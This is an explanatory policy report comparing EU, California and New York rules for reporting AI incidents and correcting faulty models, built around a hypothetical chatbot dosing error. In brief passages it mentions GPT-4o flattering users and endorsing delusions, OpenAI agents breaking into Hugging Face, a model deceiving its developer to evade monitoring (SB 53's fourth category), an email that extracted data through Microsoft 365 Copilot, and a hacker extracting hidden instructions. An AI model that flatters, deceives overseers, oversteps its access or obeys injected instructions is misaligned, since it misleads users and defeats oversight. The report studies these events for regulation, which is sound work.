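The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, which are classified by their use and include many medical devices, hiring tools and programs that rank emergency calls. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the EU's July 2026 changes.

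The two American laws cover only developers of "frontier models". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines these as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the reporting rules of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act: most capable models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
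|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider, which developed the system or sells it under its own name | The model's developer | The model's developer | The model's developer |
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | A serious incident involving the model | Any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
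| Deadline | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger |
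| Recipient | The national regulator where the incident happened, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California |
| What becomes public | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |
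| Start | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

New York's reporting deadline starts on less evidence than California's. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed copying California's 15-day deadline and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely happened, but legislators won the stricter version. A developer with several credible complaints could therefore investigate for weeks before California's deadline started, while in New York the complaints alone might start the 72-hour deadline.

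Under Article 73, a provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate the incident, but until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This matters most for a hosted service, because its developer could otherwise replace the faulty model within hours, and then nobody could reproduce the mistake.

### Which EU duties apply now

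The July changes came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the high-risk rules had been due to start on 2 August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

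Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026 because it is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not cover. But the postponed sections contain the test for which systems are high-risk. Until that test applies, a company can argue, probably successfully, that it has no high-risk system to report on.

Developers of the most capable models have had to report incidents since August 2025, though those whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

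### The code for the most capable models

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires developers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, along with possible ways to correct them. It doesn't give a deadline in days. A code of practice fills this gap for developers that sign it. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signing is voluntary, and European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) warns that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

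Because a developer may never hear of an incident, under the code signatories should also look for incidents in news reports, police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and integrators to contact them. A developer of open weights can do all of this without seeing any prompts, but it would still miss an overdose that the hospital discussed only internally.

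The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is between the two thresholds. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from this duty. But many open-weight models are small enough to fall below both thresholds, and a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines is likely to choose a small one.

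### The hospital's duty to tell the provider

The AI Act also requires customers to tell a provider about risks it cannot see after a sale. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide*, Article 26 requires deployers to tell the provider immediately when they have reason to think a high-risk system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

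Suppose an ambulance service buys a program that ranks emergency calls, and a patient dies after the program marks a heart attack as minor. The ambulance service must tell the provider, which then has at most ten days to report the death to the regulator. If the ambulance service can't reach the provider, it must report the death itself. It must also keep any logs under its control for at least six months, whereas some hosted services keep text for 30 days.

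The deployer's duty is broader than the provider's because it covers risks even when nobody was hurt. If a dispatcher noticed the low ranking and sent an ambulance anyway, nobody would need to report it to the regulator, but the deployer should still tell the provider. US device rules give hospitals no such duty.

The duty has three limits. It starts only in December 2027 or August 2028, because Article 26 is in one of the postponed sections. It also depends on the deployer suspecting the software rather than its own staff. And when the software uses an open-weight model, the report may not reach the model's developer. If a small company built the call-ranking program on such a model, the ambulance service must tell that company, but the Act does not appear to require the company to tell the developer. The developer and every other company that used the same weights could remain unaware of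 the fault.

If the ambulance service downloaded and adapted the model itself, it would probably count as the provider as well as the deployer. It would then have to report incidents involving its own system to the regulator. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not when someone supplies or uses them for a high-risk purpose.

### Why California's law does not cover the overdose

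SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

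A single injury can count under the first and third kinds, but the morphine case fits neither. The assistant answered a question badly, but nobody had stolen or altered its weights, and it had not escaped anyone's control.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Even 60 overdoses would probably not qualify, because a wrong dose that a nurse reads and gives fits none of these descriptions. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York adopted California's definition in its final law, replacing an earlier version that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

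Some serious failures of frontier models may not be reportable. Under the California definition, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved the agents deceiving OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes.

California's choice is defensible if the law is meant to give emergency officials early notice of disasters. An office that handles earthquakes and wildfires is not well suited to investigating small numerical errors. But the law leaves ordinary injuries to other regulators, and there may be none for a general chatbot.

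### The overdose in each deployment mode

| Deployment mode | Who must report in the EU | California or New York | What could prevent a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service: the nurse asks a general chatbot | The developer, if its model is among the most capable | Nobody | The developer never hears about the child |
| Product sale: the hospital buys software made for calculating doses | The maker, under medical device law | Nobody, under these laws | The hospital blames the nurse |
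| Open weights: a small company adapts a model and sells it as a dosing assistant | That company, under medical device law; also the model's developer, if the model is among the most capable | Nobody, under these laws | The company doesn't tell the developer, or the model is too small to be covered |

The hosted chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, because classification under the AI Act depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions and advertising. If the developer had promoted the chatbot to hospitals for calculating doses, it could be high-risk. Otherwise, only the duty on the most capable models applies. The child needed emergency treatment, which probably counts as serious harm. A developer that had signed the code would have 15 days to report, from when it learned that its model was involved.

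The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 suggests that the developer could not avoid reporting by arguing that the nurse, not the model, gave the dose. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* cites the draft's example of a reportable incident in which an AI system gives a wrong medical analysis that harms the patient only after a clinician acts on it. The guidance does not cover the separate duty for general-purpose models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* points out, but the AI Office would have little reason to treat indirect harm differently there.

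Dosing software that the hospital buys is probably a medical device. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only about breaches of fundamental rights, for example if a program gave worse advice about patients of one ethnic group. The overdose would instead be reported to the regulator under the EU's medical device rules, which have similar deadlines. This avoids duplicate reports, but the authorities that supervise AI may not learn that an AI model caused the overdose. In the United States, the FDA's reporting rules would apply if the software was a medical device.

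Open weights separate the party that must report an incident from the party that learns of it. SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, because its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it. But the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that does not run the model itself may never discover one. The small company that does hear from hospitals is not a frontier developer under SB 53, because it did not use enough computing power itself. It would have no duty to report under that law even if its customers had suffered a catastrophe.

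Two of SB 53's four incident categories also cover much less once a developer publishes the weights. Access is hardly unauthorised when anyone may download the file, and a copy running on somebody else's machine cannot easily deceive the developer's monitors because the developer has none there.

New York's "reasonable belief" trigger helps a little, since a convincing newspaper article could start the 72 hours, but it does not require the developer to look for such articles. Two provisions of SB 53 could bring developers more information. When releasing a model, every frontier developer must publish a way for people to contact it. A large frontier developer must also describe how it identifies critical safety incidents and follow that description. A large open-weight developer could meet this second requirement with the kind of search that the EU code recommends.

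### Whether a report can be used in court

Reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act are exempt from public-records requests, so a journalist or a victim's lawyer cannot get one from the state that way. The exemption protects a company less from liability than from publicity, because the text of SB 53 does not prevent a plaintiff from using a report as evidence, and in a relevant lawsuit the plaintiff's lawyer could request the company's copy through discovery.

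New York's RAISE Act is similar. Victims cannot sue a company simply for breaking the Act, but it leaves their other legal rights unchanged, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information. The Act also lets a large developer argue that someone else caused the harm. The office that receives a report must consider passing it to the state's attorney general, who can sue the developer for breaking the reporting rules.

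In the EU, authorities must protect trade secrets in the reports they receive. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the EU's new product liability rules, however, a judge could still order the developer to disclose the report to an injured person with a plausible claim.

A report could hurt a company most in a failure-to-warn lawsuit, but the law still requires a company that knows of a reportable incident to report it. Companies can avoid learning of incidents, though, because these laws impose fairly weak duties to look for them. The exception is the EU's rules on monitoring high-risk systems, which are not yet in practical use.

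Penalties for not reporting also differ widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but face no fine under the state's law, SB 53, if they don't. New York also fines only large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An EU fine could reach $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

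### Protection for employees

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

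This protection is strong but covers only catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53, so it would not help an engineer worried about morphine doses. It also might not cover the outside contractors who read ChatGPT conversations, since they are not the developer's employees. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees, but mainly when they report illegal conduct.

The RAISE Act has no section devoted to employees, judging by the list of sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). New York's general labour law may still suit the worried engineer better than SB 53, because it protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken.

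The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower rules to anyone, including contractors, who reports a breach of the Act that they learned of through their work. Those rules could protect an engineer who revealed that a developer had hidden a serious incident. It is less clear that they would protect someone who reported a dangerous fault that the Act did not require the company to report.

### Reports so far and the federal challenge

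There appears to be no published count of reports under any of these laws as of early December 2026. California has accepted reports since it opened the online portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The first public summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that a year without one is quite possible, so a total of zero would be hard to interpret and would not show how often chatbots injure people.

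The two state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Government Technology reports that states that do not comply risk losing federal broadband money. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul still signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

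Both states have prepared for a federal law that might replace theirs. Each can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, so that a developer that follows the federal rule also complies with the state's. New York would still require a copy of each report.

### Near misses and reports from the public

Suppose an AI assistant sometimes suggests ten times the correct dose, and pharmacists catch 19 of every 20 such errors. If the law required reports only of injuries, the developer would get one report instead of a possible 20, and the first might arrive only after a child was hurt. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a separate term that covers the errors pharmacists catch. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident a "hazard", as Ezell and colleagues explain.

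Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by the researchers Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase to make companies report every AI incident, including minor ones and near misses. One argument for this is that some harms look trivial in a single report but serious in total. Current laws only partly do this. For example, California's fourth category, a model that deceives its developer, applies even if no one was harmed.

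The objection is that companies would have to write, and officials read, an enormous number of reports. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users received a dangerous answer each week, and OpenAI had to report each case, it would send about 10,000 reports a week, or half a million a year. The FDA already receives about twice as many device reports, so this volume is possible, but many of the FDA's reports are late or vague. Officials would also need a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether the same failure, repeated across many uses of one model, is one incident or many.

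Reports from the public raise a similar problem, although the people harmed may be the only ones who know about an incident. California and New York both accept these reports, but officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The form must also ask why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The child's parents would struggle to answer the second question, and the injury would not qualify as a critical safety incident. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a regulator that a company has broken the Act, but a parent may know only that a child was injured.

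The contents of reports matter as much as their number. California's form must collect the date, a short description and the two points above, but need not collect the model version or the prompt. Sidhu and colleagues report that the Commission's template has a field for software versions, which would help engineers more, but that its questions about who was affected focus on users, which the child was not.

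Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what belongs in a report and what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it. That distinction could make near-miss reporting manageable. A company could report each new kind of dangerous fault promptly, then send a quarterly count of repeats with the model version and a few examples, while keeping the full logs for a fixed period. Regulators could begin with uses in which one wrong answer can kill, such as drug dosing. For open weights, the integrator or the hospital would have to report, because they have the logs, and they would have to name the original model on the form so that its developer could receive a copy.

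## Correcting a fault: hosted updates, patches, recalls and downloaded copies

A developer that knows its assistant drops decimal points still has to get a correction to every hospital that uses it. A host only has to change its own model. The maker of a sold product must reach each device, and a developer of open weights cannot replace or delete the copies that other people already have.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model

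The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT overly flattering, shows how quickly a host can reverse a mistake. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update did well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it although some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers had no figures to support this because none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

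| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change its standing instructions as a stopgap |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version back; paying users get it later that day |

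The details for 29 April come from The Decoder (2025). Users had meanwhile found that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they suggested and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat (2025).

OpenAI therefore needed about three days to recognise the fault and two more to remove it, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a faster rollback. The response was fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days could expose a very large number of them to the fault.

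Hosted services do not always recover quickly from ordinary technical faults. Among the Microsoft incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, a quarter of those in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49 hours. Nearly half of the incidents needed only monitoring, but in 28% engineers had to write an urgent change to the code or settings. These incidents took longest because the change itself needed checking.

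OpenAI could also return to a version without the new fault. That would not work for the morphine error if every earlier version drops decimal points too. The developer could, within hours, make the assistant refuse questions about doses, but retraining it to answer them correctly might take weeks. Even in the GPT-4o case, the rollback solved only part of the problem, because users had complained to OpenAI's executives in March, before the update existed.

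A host can also find it hard to withdraw a model that people like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Many APIs also let business customers stay on a fixed version so that their own software keeps behaving predictably. A correction may not reach those customers until they choose to switch.

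### Automatic crash reports

Companies and volunteers have supplied ordinary software in all three ways for decades, so its record of repairs is longer than AI's. When a program runs on customers' own computers, its maker first has to learn which faults to fix.

*Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes how Microsoft has collected crash reports since 1999 through Windows Error Reporting, which covered about a billion computers when the study appeared. When a program crashes, Windows asks the user for permission to send a report. Microsoft's servers then group reports that probably share a cause into "buckets". Most reports only add one to a bucket's count. If engineers need more information about a fault, the system can collect more of the computer's memory the next time the fault occurs.

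Engineers can see from the counts which faults affect the most people. In an early internal version of Office 2010, the top 20 faults caused 30% to 50% of all error reports. Comparing many reports can also help engineers find a cause they would miss in any single report. For example, many computers were crashing in a part of Windows that records events, and 96% of them had the same driver from another company. That company then found the bug in its code.

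Across several Microsoft products, engineers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported automatically as one that a person reported directly. The study attributes this to automatic reports recording the program's internal state, while people describe only the symptoms. Similarly, a nurse who reports only that the assistant gave a wrong dose is describing a symptom.

Windows Error Reporting also helps deliver repairs. In 47% of reports about crashes in the core of Windows, the system could direct the user to an update or a workaround. The volume of later reports shows whether a repair has spread. In February 2007, a malicious program called Renos was causing almost 1.2 million crash reports a day. Microsoft sent out a remedy on 27 February, and within three days the daily number had fallen below 100,000.

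All this depends on the computer detecting a failure. A wrong dose causes no crash, so it would produce neither the first report nor the later fall in reports. If hospitals reported rejected doses to suppliers, a supplier could compare how many were rejected before and after an update.

Automatic updates can spread a fault as quickly as a fix. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often could not start properly, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. A hospital may therefore have good reason to test an update for a week before installing it.

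### Security flaws in hosted and installed software

Researchers who report a security flaw privately, as people do with Drupal, usually agree not to publish it for a set period, often 90 days, while the maker prepares a fix. When customers run the software themselves, attackers can study the released fix to identify the flaw, then exploit it in copies that customers haven't yet updated.

In January 2021, a researcher at the Taiwanese company DEVCORE told Microsoft about flaws in Exchange, a program that many organisations use to run email on their own servers. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws when Microsoft released fixes on 2 March. Microsoft said on 12 March that about 82,000 of the nearly 400,000 Exchange servers on the internet still needed the fixes. Installing them did not remove intruders who had already got in. In April the FBI got a court's permission to delete attackers'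 back doors from hundreds of American servers whose owners had not removed them. The flaws did not affect Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted version, so its customers had nothing to install.

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an email could extract confidential information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, a hosted AI product. They told Microsoft privately, and it fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Microsoft said that no customer had been affected and that nobody needed to do anything.

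The Copilot fix took about four months, twice as long as the Exchange fix, so hosting did not speed up the engineering. Hosting helped once the fix was in place, because no unpatched copies remained for attackers to find. But during those four months, customers could not protect themselves or even know that they needed to.

### Log4j and the slow spread of free fixes

Log4j is a free tool that programmers add to Java software to keep logs. In late 2021 its volunteer maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation received a private report of a flaw, called Log4Shell, that could let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to log a particular line of text. They released a fix within about three weeks, and several more as people found further problems. According to ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*, attackers made nearly a million attempts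 to exploit the flaw in the 72 hours after it became public.

The fix was free and the publicity was enormous, yet many programmers continued to download the old versions:

| Period | Share of Log4j downloads that were vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Early 2022, more than a month after the fix | About 30% |
| 2022, in a separate study | 40% |
| 2024, almost three years after discovery | 13% |
| 2025 | About 13% |

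The first figure comes from Apache president David Nalley's testimony to the US Senate, as reported in ASIS International's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell*. The next two come from the software company Sonatype, as reported by SC Media. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* gives the figure for 2025. Programmers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times that year, and about 40 million of those downloads were of vulnerable versions. Sonatype later raised the 40 million to 42 million. Among ten large countries, the vulnerable share ranged from 8% to 29%, and was highest in India.

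Like Hugging Face's counts, these figures measure downloads, not use, and some of the programs that contain Log4j may not be exposed to attack. Sonatype sells tools for managing this problem, so it has a commercial reason to publicise it. But it also runs the repository that distributes Log4j, so it can count the downloads directly, and its figures show a striking lack of progress since 2024.

Sonatype found that about 95% of the vulnerable components that programmers downloaded already had a safer version, and only about 0.5% had no fix at all. A shortage of fixes therefore does not explain why programmers still download vulnerable versions of Log4j. A more likely reason is that they often get Log4j inside some other component and do not know they have it. A hospital is in the same position when its assistant contains an open-weight model that the hospital has never heard of.

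Open weights are probably harder to update than Log4j. A programmer can often replace an old version of Log4j with a new one and change little else. An integrator that has fine-tuned a model would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights and retest the whole product. If the faulty model otherwise works well, a small company may decide the update is not worth the cost. Attackers do not search the internet for assistants that mishandle decimals, so the company also lacks the most urgent reason to update.

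Withdrawing the old weights would not solve this problem. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model. Some programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working, but people had already saved copies and soon offered them elsewhere. A repository can still put a clear warning on the old version, which would at least reach people who download it later.

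After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that with an open-source model "you can't roll these things back". That is true for the developer, but each user can return to an older copy without asking anyone. Users of an open model would also have received the flattering version only if they, or whoever ran the model for them, had installed it.

### The EU's new reporting duties

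Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report two kinds of security problem. The first is an "actively exploited vulnerability", a flaw that an attacker has reliably been shown to have used. The second is a severe incident that affects the product's security. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines:

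| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

The maker files each report once, through an online platform. The report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, which passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases the team can delay passing it on, for example if wider circulation would create a security risk. The duty to report covers products that were already on the market, but not attacks that the maker knew about before 11 September.

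Makers must also tell affected users, although Addleshaw Goddard notes that they can tailor the notice to the risk and need not make a public announcement. A company with a customer list can contact its users directly, but the developer of a free download may have no way to reach them except publicly.

The final report on a vulnerability is due only after a fix exists, so the reporting rules set no deadline for repair. Other parts of the Act, which apply from 11 December 2027, will require makers to deal with vulnerabilities without delay and to supply security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and that authorities can order a recall or take a product off the market.

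The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as software foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but do not sell it themselves. Their reporting duties do not start until December 2027 and apply only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. They must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but authorities cannot fine them. These lighter duties are sensible for a foundation that relies on volunteers, but a company that publishes open weights to attract paying customers would probably count as a manufacturer, with the full duties.

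There are no published results yet. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* confirms that the platform was running in November 2026 but gives no number of reports. ENISA's first report on trends is due within 24 months of the start, so it may not appear until September 2028. The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports of near misses, but it will later.

The Act would do little about the tenfold dose, because it concerns security rather than accuracy. It also excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own EU rules. It mostly leaves out purely hosted services, although it covers servers that an installed product needs to function. The Act may therefore cover a chatbot's phone app but not the same chatbot in a web browser.

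### When a repair can be used as evidence

A company might hesitate to fix a fault if a plaintiff could present the fix to a jury as an admission. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff in a US federal court cannot prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to a later step that would have made the injury less likely. If the developer adds a check on abnormal doses a month after the child's overdose, the parents cannot tell the jury that the new check proves the old assistant was defective.

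The parents can use the repair for other purposes. If the developer argues that no such check was feasible, they can show that it built one. If the developer denies that it controlled the version the hospital was using, they can show that it sent an update to that version. They can also use the repair to contradict a witness, although courts limit this use so that it does not defeat the rule.

The rule has other gaps. Many courts apply it only to repairs by the defendant, so if the parents sue the model's developer, they might be able to tell the jury that the integrator had added a check. Many courts also hold that an investigation after an accident is not a repair, so an engineer's report on the cause may be admissible even when the resulting fix is not. The rule also limits only what a jury hears, so the parents' lawyers can usually still obtain records of the repair through discovery.

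Rule 407 keeps a repair out of evidence only if it was made after the plaintiff's injury, and this timing requirement is where deployment mode matters most. If a host corrects its model in April, few people can be injured by the same fault in June. But if a developer publishes corrected weights in April and a hospital is still using the old ones in June, a patient injured then can use the April correction as evidence. The same could happen with every old copy still in use. A developer of open weights may therefore see more legal risk in publishing a fix than a host would, although knowing about the fault and publishing nothing would also be risky.

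State courts have their own rules. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version does not apply to strict liability claims. It reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a product unsafe, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair from a jury. If ChatGPT counts as a product in the coordinated cases in California's courts, the plaintiffs could probably present later safeguards, such as the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025, to support their claims of defective design.

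### Duties to warn and powers to recall

Some faults are discovered only after a sale. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller must then warn customers if a reasonable seller would do so. Courts consider whether the seller knew or should have known of a substantial risk, whether it could identify the people in danger, whether a warning could reach them and be useful, and whether the risk was serious enough to justify the effort. Not every state accepts this duty.

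A host can easily meet these conditions because it can display a message to every user. It also needs to warn users about earlier answers, because correcting the model does not correct doses that nurses have already written down. A device maker usually knows which hospitals bought its pumps. A developer of open weights may not be able to identify any of the hospitals using its model, so a court would probably expect no more than a notice on the model's page and a message to any integrators the developer knows.

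A seller's duty to warn about a defect does not include a duty to repair it. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government orders a recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Recalls therefore depend mainly on regulators. NHTSA can require a car maker to fix a safety defect for free, and the FDA can order the recall of a medical device that could cause serious injury or death, though makers usually act before it does. No US agency has a similar power designed for general chatbots.

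A manufacturer can carry out a recall through a software update, without asking customers to return the product. Tesla did this in December 2023, when it recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. But in April 2024 NHTSA began to investigate whether the remedy worked, after cars that had received it crashed. The agency also noted that drivers had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily reverse that part.

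The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that hosts its own model could comply within a day. A developer of open weights could remove its own files and ask repositories to do the same, but nobody could force a hospital, for example, to delete a downloaded copy without first finding out that the hospital had one.

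### Silent fixes and version records

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. Outsiders had to work out what had changed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its hidden instructions, and then compared them with the instructions after the rollback. That comparison could not reveal any changes in the weights, which only OpenAI could examine. OpenAI's second account was much fuller. The programmer Simon Willison, who had criticised the first account as thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison (2025)).

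If a host corrects a fault without telling anyone, it may remove the best evidence that the fault existed. Suppose a developer notices the decimal error and fixes it the day after the child's overdose. A month later, the parents' expert asks the assistant the nurse's question and gets the right answer every time. A screenshot would prove that the assistant once gave a wrong answer, but not how often it did so or whether a simple test would have caught it. Under Rule 407, the parents generally could not use the fix itself to prove the defect either.

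The duty to preserve evidence for an expected lawsuit should cover the old model, but the developer may not know about the child when it makes the change. The AI Act's rule against altering a system before reporting a serious incident also applies only if the provider knows about the incident. Other children could be hurt if the repair is delayed, so the developer should fix the fault at once and keep a copy of what it replaced.

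Four kinds of record would make this possible:

- **A version label on every answer.** It should change whenever the developer changes the weights, standing instructions, filters, settings or tools.
- **A log of who received which version.** The date alone is not enough. On 29 April 2025, for example, free and paying ChatGPT users could have been using different versions of GPT-4o, and companies often try out a change on a small group first.
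- **A stored copy of each version** that an expert could run under a court's supervision.
- **A public list of changes that affect safety**, with dates and a plain description of the fault.

Storing old versions would cost little. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 700 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which fits on a single hard drive. Keeping the old software and suitable machines available would cost more, but the developer would need to run an old version only when someone had a serious claim. The labels would contain none of the user's text, so a hospital could agree to them even if its contract bars the developer from storing the hospital's conversations.

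Developers can fairly object to publishing everything, because a full description of a filter can help people evade it, and details of a security flaw are dangerous while other systems still have it. They could keep the technical record confidential and publish only the date, the affected versions and the kind of harm. A hospital that read "Corrected errors in calculating doses for children" would know to check its recent charts, and the notice wouldn't help an attacker.

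With open weights, a copy of the original file usually survives somewhere, but that copy does not preserve the product an integrator built from it. The small company that sells the hospital's assistant may change the assistant's instructions or drug references every week and host the result itself. It would need to keep the same four records, plus a record of the exact model version it started from.
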